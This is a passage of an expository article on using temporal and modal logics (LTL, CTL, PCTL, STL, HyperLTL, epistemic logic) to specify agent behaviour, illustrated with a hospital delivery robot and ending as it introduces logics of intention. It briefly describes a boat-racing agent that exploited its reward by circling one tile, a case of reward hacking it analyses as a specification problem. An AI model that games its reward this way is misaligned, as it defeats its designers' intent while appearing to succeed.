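# Modal and temporal logics as specification languages for agent behaviour: what they can express, what they cost to check, and why they do not remove reward misspecification

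## What does it mean to specify an agent's behaviour in logic?

Temporal logic is a formal logic for statements whose truth depends on time, such as "the parcel eventually arrives" or "two trains are never on the same stretch of track". It is one of the modal logics, which extend ordinary logic with operators for notions like necessity, knowledge, obligation and time. Computer scientists began using it in the 1970s to state what a program must do while it runs. AI researchers now use it the same way for agents, which are robots or programs that repeatedly observe their situation and choose an action. The designer writes a formula, and each run of the agent either satisfies or violates it.

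The usual alternative is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a run. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can. Much of the interest in logical specification comes from people who have found reward functions hard to write.

### The agent, its environment and its traces

Suppose a delivery robot carries meals from a hospital kitchen to a ward. At any moment, the state of the robot and its surroundings consists of where the robot is, what is on its tray and whether the floor is wet. The robot has a few actions, such as driving forward, turning, stopping and mopping. Their results depend partly on chance, since a wheel may slip.

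The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a starting state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Many textbooks include the reward function in the MDP, but rewards are easier to compare with formulas if the MDP describes only the environment and the objective is given separately.

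A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The simplest kind maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, while a more general policy may also depend on the history. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the best policy for a temporal formula needs memory of this history in general. For example, a robot has to remember whether it has visited the ward if its current state does not show this. Fixing the policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that produces each possible run with a definite probability.

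Formulas describe states through atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. The delivery robot needs four: *delivered* (the meal is at the ward), *collision* (the robot is touching something it should not), *spill* (food has just landed on the floor) and *clean* (the floor is clean). A labelling function L gives each state the set of propositions true in it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) writes this as L: S → 2^AP, where AP is the set of atomic propositions and 2^AP is the set of all its subsets. A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … yields a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula is true or false of that trace.

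Yang and colleagues usefully describe the labelling function L as a classifier. L is exact by definition in a textbook example, but on a real robot it is a bump sensor or a camera with an image-recognition network. If the sensor misses a collision, the collision is absent from the trace, and the formula is evaluated as if it had not happened.

### Linear temporal logic

The most widely used language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of single infinite traces. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give its grammar in one line:

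φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and"; "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from these in the usual way. X is "next" and U is "until". F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

The exact meanings refer to positions in the trace. Write σ for a trace and σ[i…] for what remains of it from step i on. Then, in the definition that Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, teach:

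- p is true of σ if p is in the label of step 0.
- X φ is true of σ if φ is true of σ[1…].
- F φ is true of σ if φ is true of σ[i…] for some i ≥ 0.
- G φ is true of σ if φ is true of σ[i…] for every i ≥ 0.
- φ U ψ is true of σ if ψ is true of σ[i…] for some i ≥ 0, and φ is true of σ[j…] for every j before i.

Suppose the robot sets out, spills some soup, mops it up and delivers what is left:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and ever after |
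|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | clean | spill | (none) | clean | clean, delivered |

Judged from step 0, X spill is true because the spill comes at step 1. F delivered is true because delivered holds at step 4. G ¬collision is true because no label contains a collision, while G clean is false because the floor is not clean at steps 1 and 2. The until formula clean U delivered is also false, because the floor is not clean at every step before delivery. Judged from step 1, ¬delivered U clean is true because the floor is clean again at step 3 and the robot has not delivered at steps 1 or 2.

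The whole task for the robot can now be a single formula:

**F delivered ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean)**

The specification requires that the meal eventually arrives, the robot never collides with anything, and whenever there is a spill the floor is eventually clean. The trace in the table satisfies all three clauses. The last clause must hold at every step, but it is trivially true at every step except step 1, where the spill occurs. It holds there because the floor is clean at step 3.

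Two conventions are easy to overlook. First, the present counts as part of the future, so F clean is true at any step where *clean* holds. If the floor camera lags and the label at step 1 contains both *spill* and *clean*, the third clause is satisfied immediately, even if no mopping follows. Second, traces are infinite, whereas a delivery round ends. It is common to handle this by repeating the final state forever, as the table does. A variant of the logic, called LTLf, uses finite traces instead.

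### Safety and liveness

The clauses of the robot's formula can fail in different ways. A collision is an observable violation as soon as it happens, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. No number of steps is enough to show that the robot has violated the delivery clause, because the meal might still arrive.

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider turned this difference into two definitions. They treat a property as the set of infinite sequences on which it holds. It is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be extended to one in the set. G ¬collision is therefore safety and F delivered is liveness. G(spill → F clean) is also liveness, although it begins with "always", because any finite sequence, however many spills it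 leaves unmopped, can be extended with a clean floor so that the formula holds. Alpern and Schneider call this pattern "leads-to".

The full formula is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because once a collision has happened, no continuation of the run can satisfy it. It is not a safety property because a run that drives around forever without colliding or delivering violates it, but at no identifiable step. Such mixtures are normal, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Here, G ¬collision is the safety part and the other two clauses are the liveness part. Until formulas split in the same way. For example, ¬collision U delivered requires that no collision happens before delivery and that delivery happens.

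Safety and liveness require different proofs. A safety proof shows that some condition is preserved by every step, while a liveness proof shows that some measure of remaining work keeps shrinking until it runs out. Someone watching the robot can catch a safety violation as it occurs, but can never establish from a finite run that F delivered has failed. Designers who want to be able to observe a failure can set a deadline. "Delivered within 200 steps" is a safety property, since its violation shows at step 200.

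The definition of liveness requires only that a continuation satisfying the property exist as a sequence of labels, even if the agent cannot physically produce it. A robot whose mop has fallen off may have no way to clean the floor, but its run so far still does not violate G(spill → F clean).

### The same task as a reward function

With a reward function, the designer would pay the robot, say, 10 points for delivering, charge it some number for each collision, and charge it again for every step that a spill stays on the floor. The robot's objective is then the expected discounted reward,

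J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, π is the policy, and E is the average over the runs that π produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite.

For a formula φ, the corresponding quantity is the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run under π yields a trace on which φ is true. It is well defined for every LTL formula because, as *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) notes, the set of satisfying runs can always be assigned a probability. The best policy is the one that maximises the satisfaction probability.

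Discounted reward and satisfaction probability can rank policies differently, as in a small MDP from a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. From the start, one action is a gamble that leads immediately to either the goal or a dead end, with equal probability. Another action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step. Once at the goal, the agent stays there and receives a reward of 1 at every step. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted reward is γ/(2(1−γ)) for the gamble and εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)) for waiting. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, these are 4.5 and about 2.8, so the gamble ranks higher. But waiting ranks higher for the formula F goal, which it satisfies with probability 1 because an agent that keeps trying eventually reaches the goal, while the gamble satisfies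 it with probability 0.5.

The right ranking depends on what the designer cares about. A hospital that wants its soup hot may well prefer the gamble, and F delivered is true whether the delivery comes in five minutes or next year.

A second example concerns penalties and shows a more serious problem with rewards. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should maximize its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision. One route passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal without entering a bad state, except that with probability p the agent slips into one and stays stuck there. Only the second route can succeed. Suppose γ = 0.8 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state. If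 p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent take the second route, but if p = 0.3, no penalty is large enough to do so.

Being stuck forever has a discounted penalty of 4r, so the expected penalty is 4pr on the second route, against 0.8r for the certain single step on the first. Once p reaches 0.2, the second route has at least as much expected penalty as the first, and raising r no longer helps. Discounted reward counts visits to bad states, while the designer cared only whether there were any. The formula ¬bad U goal expresses that requirement and stays the same whatever p is. Littman and colleagues also show how to fix the reward: give the agent one bit of memory for whether it has already been in a bad state, and penalise it only the first time. The example is therefore an objection only to rewards that depend on the current state alone.

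Littman and colleagues regard a reward function as the natural choice when all the outcomes can be valued in one unit, such as money, time or energy. A formula alone assigns no such values, so under the robot's formula, a run that scuffs one wall fails just as completely as a run that injures a patient.

### From program verification to learning agents

This use of logic began with programs rather than agents. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) was about proving programs correct, particularly programs such as operating systems that should never halt. The older notion of correctness, that a program ends with the right output, does not fit them. Pnueli proposed that most of the properties that matter are either invariance, where something holds throughout, or eventuality, where one thing sooner or later follows whenever another occurs. He expressed both using only the operators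 F and G. His formula for a system that answers every request, G(p → F q) in today's notation, has the same form as the robot's spill clause. All his examples were programs, though he remarked that the framework would also cover programs that drive robots.

In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1982) used a branching-time logic, in which a formula can refer to several possible futures, not just one trace. With Sistla, they then gave a procedure for checking a finite-state system against such a formula by computer, and offered it as a practical alternative to proofs by hand in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*. This kind of checking is now called model checking.

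Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted these languages much later, because they had trouble with rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that reward design mixes up stating what the agent should accomplish with giving it enough feedback along the way to learn it. A formula only states what the agent should accomplish, often briefly. Yang and colleagues write three classic control exercises as G up (keep a pole balanced on a cart), F goal (get a car up a hill) and F G up (swing a pendulum up and hold it there). Formulas also combine easily, so a designer can add a clause without retuning the numbers in the others. Recent systems also use formulas as instructions. Giuri and colleagues train a single policy that tries to carry out LTL formulas it has not seen before, without further training.

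Another hope was that logic would stop agents from exploiting loopholes. Alechina and Logan use the example of a simulated boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The agent learned to shuttle back and forth over one tile and never went round the course. In their LTL version, a boat that has touched one tile must not touch it again before it reaches the next. This rules out the shuttling but still allows a boat that never touches a tile, because every clause begins with "if the boat is on this tile".

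Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis summary with the same title as the tutorial, lists coarse or under-specified formulas and the computational difficulty of enforcing safety at scale among the approach's main practical limits. Anyone who wants to specify an agent in logic therefore needs to know what these languages can express about goals, knowledge and obligations, how much computation it takes to check that an agent (possibly one run by a neural network) satisfies the formula, and whether specifying behaviour in logic gets the designer what they wanted.

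## What can temporal logic say about behaviour over time?

A formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it. The expressive power of a logic is the collection of sets that its formulas can define. If no formula defines exactly the set of traces a designer wants, the designer has to accept a different set or use a different logic.

LTL goes a long way with a few patterns. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list several that suit robots. G F φ requires φ to keep recurring forever, as on a patrol. F G φ requires φ to hold permanently from some step on, as when a machine settles into a stable position. They combine such patterns into a task for an indoor robot:

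G F kitchen ∧ G(kitchen → X room) ∧ G F recharge ∧ G wifi ∧ ¬G epoxy

The robot should keep surveying the kitchen, go to the meeting room straight after each kitchen visit, keep recharging, stay within wifi range and avoid a floor coated with epoxy. The last requirement is mistakenly written as ¬G epoxy, which excludes only runs in which the robot is always on the epoxy floor. A robot that drives across the floor every day therefore satisfies it. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which excludes every run in which the robot is ever on the floor.

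### Kamp's theorem

Logicians measure the power of LTL against first-order logic, in which a formula can name time points directly. Its variables x, y, z stand for steps of the trace, x < y means that x comes before y, and spill(x) means that *spill* holds at step x. The quantifiers are ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all"). "Two spills occur with no cleaning in between" becomes

∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ spill(x) ∧ spill(y) ∧ ∀z (x < z < y → ¬clean(z))).

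The LTL version, F(spill ∧ X(¬clean U spill)), has no variables for time points. It is not obvious that every first-order formula can be translated this way, because a first-order formula can compare any number of time points at once, while LTL has only a current step and operators that move forward from it.

Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 thesis that the translation exists for a temporal logic with "until" and its mirror image "since", which refers to the past. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi later showed that "until" alone is enough when time runs in steps 0, 1, 2, … and the formula concerns only the present and future. Under these conditions, LTL can express exactly what first-order logic can.

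Kamp's proof took more than 100 pages. Rabinovich (2014) gives a much shorter one in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem*. It uses statements of the form "there are time points x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ such that certain facts hold at each point and certain facts hold throughout each gap". Such a statement translates directly into nested untils, one for each gap. The hard part is proving that its negation is equivalent to a disjunction of statements of the same form. Once Rabinovich has proved this, every first-order formula can be built up piece by piece.

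The theorem does not bound the length of the translation, which can be enormous. Rabinovich notes that for any fixed number of nested exponentials, some first-order formula has no temporal equivalent shorter than that many exponentials applied to its own length. A designer may therefore know that an equivalent LTL formula exists even though it is too long to write down.

### Why LTL cannot count modulo two

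Suppose the delivery robot must check its battery at every even step (0, 2, 4, …), while checking is optional at odd steps. This requirement is easy to state in English, but Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula captures it.

A first attempt such as p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p), where p means that the robot checks its battery, is too strict. It makes the robot alternate between checking and not checking, so it rules out a robot that checks at every step, even though that robot meets the requirement.

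Every other attempt fails too. Let τᵢ be the trace on which p holds at steps 0 to i−1, fails at step i and holds forever after. Wolper shows that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every τᵢ with i > n, so it has the same truth value on τₙ₊₁ and τₙ₊₂. But one of these traces misses a check at an odd step, which is allowed, and the other misses one at an even step, which is not. The formula therefore does not express the requirement.

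The proof works up from the smallest formulas:

- The proposition p depends only on step 0, where it holds on all these traces. "Not" and "and" cannot introduce a difference between traces on which their parts agree.
- X φ has the same value on τᵢ as φ has on τᵢ₋₁, because moving on one step removes one p from the front. Since φ contains one X fewer, the claim for φ covers this case.
- φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). As long as i > n, both φ and ψ have constant values, so adding another p at the front just applies the same test again and the result does not change.

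The argument rules out "every third step" and any other fixed period in the same way. First-order logic fails here as well, by Kamp's theorem. What both lack is a way to refer to a whole set of time points, such as the even ones. Wolper's repair in logical terms is to assert that some extra proposition q exists which is true at step 0, alternates from then on, and is true only where p is:

∃q (q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) ∧ G(q → p))

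If such quantifiers are allowed everywhere, deciding whether a formula can be true takes an enormous amount of computation. Wolper therefore proposed adding operators defined by simple grammars, which cover every regular pattern of this kind without making that decision harder than it is for LTL. An engineer can often avoid both extensions by adding a clock bit *even* to the robot's state and writing G(even → p), which is an ordinary LTL formula.

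### A hierarchy of LTL formulas

The split into safety and liveness puts quite different requirements under liveness, such as "the meal arrives once", "the robot recharges again and again" and "the robot eventually parks for good". Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, separate them by how often something good has to happen.

Their construction starts from a set of finite beginnings of traces that count as good. For G ¬collision, a beginning is good if it contains no collision, and every beginning of the run has to be good. For F delivered, a beginning is good if it contains a delivery, and one good beginning is enough. Two more classes require infinitely many good beginnings, or only good ones from some point on. With the combinations of these, and with the formulas that a fixed number of steps always settles, there are seven classes in the version that Yang and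 colleagues use:

| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Something that a fixed number of steps always settles | clean ∧ X clean |
| Safety | Every beginning is good | G ¬collision |
| Guarantee | At least one beginning is good | F delivered |
| Obligation | A logical combination of safety and guarantee | F delivered ∧ G ¬collision |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many beginnings are good | G F recharge |
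| Persistence | All beginnings are good from some step on | F G parked |
| Reactivity | A logical combination of recurrence and persistence | G F recharge ∧ F G clean |

Obligation contains safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains everything LTL can express. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee. Negation swaps safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence. For example, "not always clean" means "at some point dirty", and "not infinitely many recharges" means "from some point on, no recharge".

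The robot's spill clause, G(spill → F clean), is a recurrence formula. It holds exactly when infinitely many beginnings of a run leave no spill waiting to be mopped. Manna and Pnueli show that each of the four basic classes is closed under "and", so the robot's whole specification, including its delivery and collision clauses, is also a recurrence formula.

A finite run of a robot can refute a safety formula or confirm a guarantee formula, but it can neither confirm nor refute formulas such as G F recharge and F G parked. G F recharge is true of a robot that recharges only once a century, and F G parked is true of one that roams for a million steps and then parks for good.

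The documentation of Spot, a software library for LTL, sorts 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 into the classes of the hierarchy. Thirty-seven are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence formulas, and six belong to other classes. This suggests that safety covers most of what people want to write and that response clauses like the robot's account for much of the rest, although the count doesn't measure how often engineers use each pattern.

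Manna and Pnueli also meant the classes as a checklist. Their example is a specification requiring that no two programs use a shared resource at the same time. A system in which no program ever uses the resource satisfies it. A specifier who checks whether any clause falls outside the safety class will notice that one is missing, but cannot use the checklist to work out what that clause should require.

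### Branching time: CTL and CTL*

Every LTL formula describes one trace at a time, but some requirements are about what could happen. For example, a hospital may want its robot always to be able to return to its charging dock, whether or not it ever does.

Computation tree logic (CTL), the branching-time logic that Clarke and Emerson used, deals with this by evaluating formulas at the states of a system. The system is a graph of states and transitions in which every state has at least one way onward. Unrolling the graph from a state gives a tree of possible futures. CTL has two path quantifiers, A ("on all paths from here") and E ("on some path from here"), and its grammar is

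φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | EX φ | EG φ | E[φ U ψ]

EX φ is true at a state if φ holds at some next state. EG φ is true if φ holds at every state along some path, and E[φ U ψ] is true if some path reaches a state where ψ holds and φ holds at every state before it. The remaining combinations are abbreviations. EF φ abbreviates E[true U φ] and means that some path reaches a state where φ holds. AG φ abbreviates ¬EF ¬φ and means that φ holds at every reachable state. AF φ abbreviates ¬EG ¬φ and means that every path reaches a state where φ holds.

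In CTL, every temporal operator must come directly after a path quantifier. CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern defined in 1983, drops this restriction and allows formulas such as A(F G p). An LTL formula φ holds of a system when all the system's traces satisfy φ, so it corresponds to Aφ in CTL*. CTL* therefore contains both LTL and CTL, neither of which contains the other.

The formula F G p is in LTL but has no equivalent in CTL. For example, suppose a robot starts out parked and at any step may receive a single call, which sends it out for one step before it parks for good. Every run satisfies F G parked, because the robot either is never called or parks permanently after the call. The obvious CTL translation is AF AG parked, which says that every path reaches a state from which the robot will certainly stay parked. This is false, because on the path where the call never comes, it could still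 come at the next step, so the robot is never certain to stay parked. A longer proof by induction shows that no other CTL formula is equivalent to F G p either.

Conversely, AG EF start ("always able to return to the start") is in CTL but has no equivalent in LTL. The proof needs only two states. The robot is either at its dock, where *start* is true, or on the ward, where *start* is false. From either place it can stay or move to the other.

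1. AG EF start is true of this system, since the dock is one step away from the ward.
2. Now lock the door from the ward to the dock, which deletes one transition. AG EF start becomes false, because the robot can enter the ward and then never get back.
3. Deleting transitions adds no traces, provided that each state keeps a way onward. Every trace of the locked system was already a trace of the open one. So any LTL formula that held of all traces before the deletion still holds afterwards.
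4. If some LTL formula were equivalent to AG EF start, it would be true of the open system by step 1, and so of the locked system by step 3. But AG EF start is false there by step 2.

The nearest LTL formula, G F start, differs in requiring the robot to return infinitely often. The open system fails this requirement because the robot may choose to stay on the ward.

A robot that stays on the ward by choice and one that is locked in produce the same trace, so the trace doesn't show whether the requirement holds. A policy that maps states to actions also removes the transitions that belong only to actions it never selects. If the policy always stays on the ward, AG EF start is false of the resulting system, even with the door open. A designer who wants the robot to be able to return therefore has to evaluate the formula on the system before the policy is applied. Even then, EF start requires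 only that some path leads back, and that path might depend on luck as well as on the robot's actions.

### Adding probability

CTL ignores how likely each path is. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probability. The formula P≥0.95[¬collision U delivered] is true at a state if, from there, the probability of delivering without a collision beforehand is at least 0.95. PCTL also has operators with step limits, such as F≤60 for "within 60 steps". Tumova and colleagues mention PCTL as a language for robots with imprecise sensors or motors.

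In the waiting state from the earlier comparison of rewards and formulas, an agent reaches its goal with probability ε = 0.05 at each step. AF goal is false because there is a path on which the agent waits forever. That path has probability zero, so P≥1[F goal] is true. With a deadline of k steps, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which first exceeds 0.95 at k = 59. P≥0.95[F≤60 goal] is therefore true, while P≥0.95[F≤50 goal] is false.

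A designer can also compute the probability that an LTL formula holds and compare it with a threshold. PCTL additionally allows one probability bound inside another. For example, P≥1[G P≥0.9[F start]] requires that, with probability 1, the robot only visits states from which it will return to the dock with probability at least 0.9. This is a probabilistic analogue of AG EF start. In a Markov decision process, these probabilities depend on the policy, so the designer must either fix a policy or state whether the bound should hold for all policies.

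### Adding real-valued signals and a score

For a physical robot, a proposition such as *collision* or *close to the door* summarises measurements. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object that this loses information. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a value just above c and a value far above it both count as violations. The difference between them matters a great deal when sensors are noisy and models are approximate.

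Signal temporal logic (STL) works on the measurements themselves. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the current vector of measurements and μ is a function the designer chooses. Its temporal operators have time intervals. For example, F_[0,4] φ means "φ holds at some time within the next 4 seconds".

An STL formula has a robustness score ρ as well as a truth value. Fainekos and Pappas first proposed such a score for temporal logic, according to *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on monitoring software, and Donzé and Maler adapted it to STL. The score of μ(x) ≥ 0 is the value of μ(x). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum of the two scores, G takes the minimum over its interval, and F takes the maximum over its interval.

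Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle for 4 seconds and come within 1 metre of the ward door at some time in those 4 seconds. Let d be its distance to the nearest obstacle and g its distance to the door. The formula is G₍₀,₄₎(d − 0.5 ≥ 0) ∧ F₍₀,₄₎(1 − g ≥ 0), and the robot records one measurement per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
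| d (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| g (m) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 − g | −7.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

The "always" clause scores 0.2, its smallest margin, and the "eventually" clause scores 0.4, its largest. The whole formula takes the lower score, min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2. A positive score means satisfaction, a negative one means violation, and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. Any other run whose values of d and g differ from these by less than 0.2 metres at every measurement also satisfies the formula. Engineers can use this margin to judge how much sensor error a run could tolerate, and some use the score as a reward when training an agent.

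The score of 0.2 does not measure how close the robot came to missing the deadline. The robot gets near the door only at the last second, and would be late if everything happened one second later. Donzé and Maler give the same kind of example, with signals that reach equal peaks but stay above the threshold for very different lengths of time. They define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the truth value changes.

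### Comparing several traces

No single run can violate a secrecy requirement. If the robot takes the east corridor when a patient is in isolation and the west corridor otherwise, visitors in the corridor can work out which patients are in isolation. Each trip is harmless in itself, and the leak comes from the difference between them.

LTL cannot express the requirement, because a system satisfies an LTL formula when each of its traces does. A system whose only trace is the east trip leaks nothing, and neither does one whose only trace is the west trip. Any LTL formula true of both systems is also true of the system that contains both traces, which does leak. The quantifiers of CTL* do not help directly, because a CTL* formula has only one path in scope at a time, as Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) explain in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*.

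Their logic HyperLTL puts quantifiers over whole traces in front of an LTL formula, and marks each proposition with the trace to which it refers. If *order* is the public request that the robot receives at step 0 and *east* is true when it uses the east corridor, the secrecy requirement is

∀π ∀π′ ((order_π ↔ order_π′) → G(east_π ↔ east_π′)).

Any two runs that begin with the same public request must have the same visible route throughout. Clarkson and colleagues call the general form of this requirement observational determinism. A program that copies a secret variable into a public one violates it.

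Observational determinism is too strict for a robot that picks its corridor by tossing a coin, since two runs with the same request may look different without revealing anything. Generalized noninterference, another HyperLTL formula that Clarkson and colleagues discuss, allows this. It has the form ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ and requires that for any two runs π and π′ there is a third, π″, that combines the secret inputs of π with everything visible in π′. Whatever a visitor sees is then compatible with every possible secret, but it may still be evidence about which one is true. Because HyperLTL has no probabilities, the formula is satisfied even if the robot goes east nine times out of ten for isolated patients and one time in ten for others, and a visitor who sees its direction can make a good guess about whether the patient is isolated.

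The choice of propositions also limits what the formula protects. Clarkson and colleagues give a program that counts a secret number down to zero. The program satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number was. HyperLTL also does not cover every requirement on sets of traces. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) points out that HyperLTL and the temporal logic of knowledge can each express things the other cannot.

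### Degrees of preference

A plain formula treats all violations alike, so it does not determine which task the robot should choose when it has enough battery left to deliver the meal or mop up a spill, but not both. It also does not rank runs that satisfy it. The designer can list formulas in order of importance, but that order is an addition to the logic.

CTL and HyperLTL have the same limitation, since their formulas are also only true or false. A PCTL formula with a probability bound of 0.95 is true both for a policy that succeeds with probability 0.96 and for one that succeeds with probability 0.999. Maximising the satisfaction probability does distinguish these policies, but as Donzé and Maler observe, each run still either satisfies the formula or does not.

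STL robustness gives each run a score, but the score may not reflect what the designer values. The score for clauses joined by "and" is the smallest of their margins, so improving any other margin leaves it unchanged. The score also depends on the choice of units. Suppose another clause requires the soup to stay above 60 °C, and it arrives at 65 °C. With distances in metres, the margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 5, so the distance to obstacles determines the score. With distances in centimetres, they are 20, 40 and 5, so the soup's temperature determines it. Tumova and colleagues mention a weighted version of STL in which the designer assigns importance to the parts of a formula, but choosing the weights brings back part of the difficulty of choosing rewards.

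## Can logic express what agents want, know and are able to do?

A temporal formula describes what happens in a run. A designer may also want to specify what agents know or are able to do, for instance that the delivery robot enters the ward only if it knows that the floor is dry, or that a nurse is always able to stop it. Logicians use the same construction, possible worlds, to define operators for knowledge, belief and goals, and they add strategies to define operators for ability.

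### Possible worlds

A possible-worlds model consists of a set of worlds, a labelling that gives the propositions true in each world, and an accessibility relation R between worlds. The "box" operator □ has the following meaning:

□φ is true at world w if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

The choice of R determines what □ means. If R leads from w to every world consistent with the agent's information at w, □ means "the agent knows that" and logicians write it K. If R leads to the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs or goals, □ becomes a belief or goal operator. For an obligation operator, R leads to worlds in which everyone does what they ought to.

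Suppose the robot waits outside the ward and can sense whether the door is open, but not whether the floor behind it is dry. There are four worlds, one for each combination of *open* and *dry*. If the door is open and the floor is dry, the robot cannot tell this world from the one where the door is open and the floor is wet. K open is true because the door is open in both. K dry is false, although the floor is dry, because it is wet in the other world. K dry is false in both worlds, so K¬K dry is true, which means the robot knows that it does not know that the floor is dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has an example of the same form, about a woman who can hear a clucking hen in her yard but not a silent dog.

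Each condition on R makes a general principle about the operator valid:

| Principle | Condition on R | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) | Goals (KD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: □φ → ¬□¬φ | Some world is accessible from every world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T: □φ → φ | Every world is accessible from itself | Yes | No | No |
| 4: □φ → □□φ | If wRu and uRv, then wRv | Yes | Yes | No |
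| 5: ¬□φ → □¬□φ | If wRu and wRv, then uRv | Yes | Yes | No |

S5 is the logic of knowledge as indistinguishability, where R links worlds that give the agent the same information. T separates knowledge from belief, because beliefs can be false. Principles 4 and 5 are more disputed. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge in 1962, rejected 5, and Timothy Williamson rejects 4 for knowledge that comes from inexact observation.

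An agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Suppose a robot is at its dock, and its position sensor cannot distinguish positions 10 cm or less apart. The robot knows that it is within 15 cm of the dock, because every position it cannot rule out is within 10 cm. If it were 10 cm away, however, it could not rule out being 20 cm away, so it would not know that it was within 15 cm. Since the robot at the dock cannot rule out being 10 cm away, it does not know that it knows.

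### Knowledge over time

To combine K with temporal operators, logicians take a world to be a run together with a step in it. Two such points are indistinguishable if the robot has made the same observations at both. The requirement about the wet floor is then

G(enter → K dry).

The plain LTL formula G(enter → dry) is weaker. If a robot enters without checking and the floor happens to be dry every time, the robot satisfies this formula but violates the version with K.

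The designer has to decide whether "the same observations" means the same current reading or the same history of readings. If the robot saw a dry floor through the window a moment ago and nobody can have spilled anything since, it knows that the floor is dry only if the definition uses the history. Whether K dry is true also depends on which runs the model contains. If the designer forgot that a pipe can leak, the model contains no run in which the floor gets wet that way, and K dry may be true in the model when the real robot has no grounds for concluding that the floor is dry.

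The operator K has a further defect, logical omniscience. It implies that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, because those consequences are true in all its accessible worlds. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then know every theorem that follows from them. Hintikka saw the problem and at first treated K as describing what is implicit in an agent's information. Later he allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to notice. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both replies fail, and that a third, by Max Cresswell, needs a repair that turns it into a model of knowledge as a relation to sentences, a view that defenders of possible worlds usually reject.

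For the robot, the "implicit" reading is often good enough. K dry then means that the robot's observations rule out a wet floor, whether or not its software has drawn that conclusion. This is a reasonable condition for entering.

### Goals and intentions

Logics of intention go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. It commits the agent to a course of action, resists reconsideration and restricts what else the agent can plan. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to capture this using only belief, preference, time and action. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give their definitions in a slightly simplified form, where Bel is belief and Pref φ means that φ is true in all the worlds the agent has chosen to aim for:

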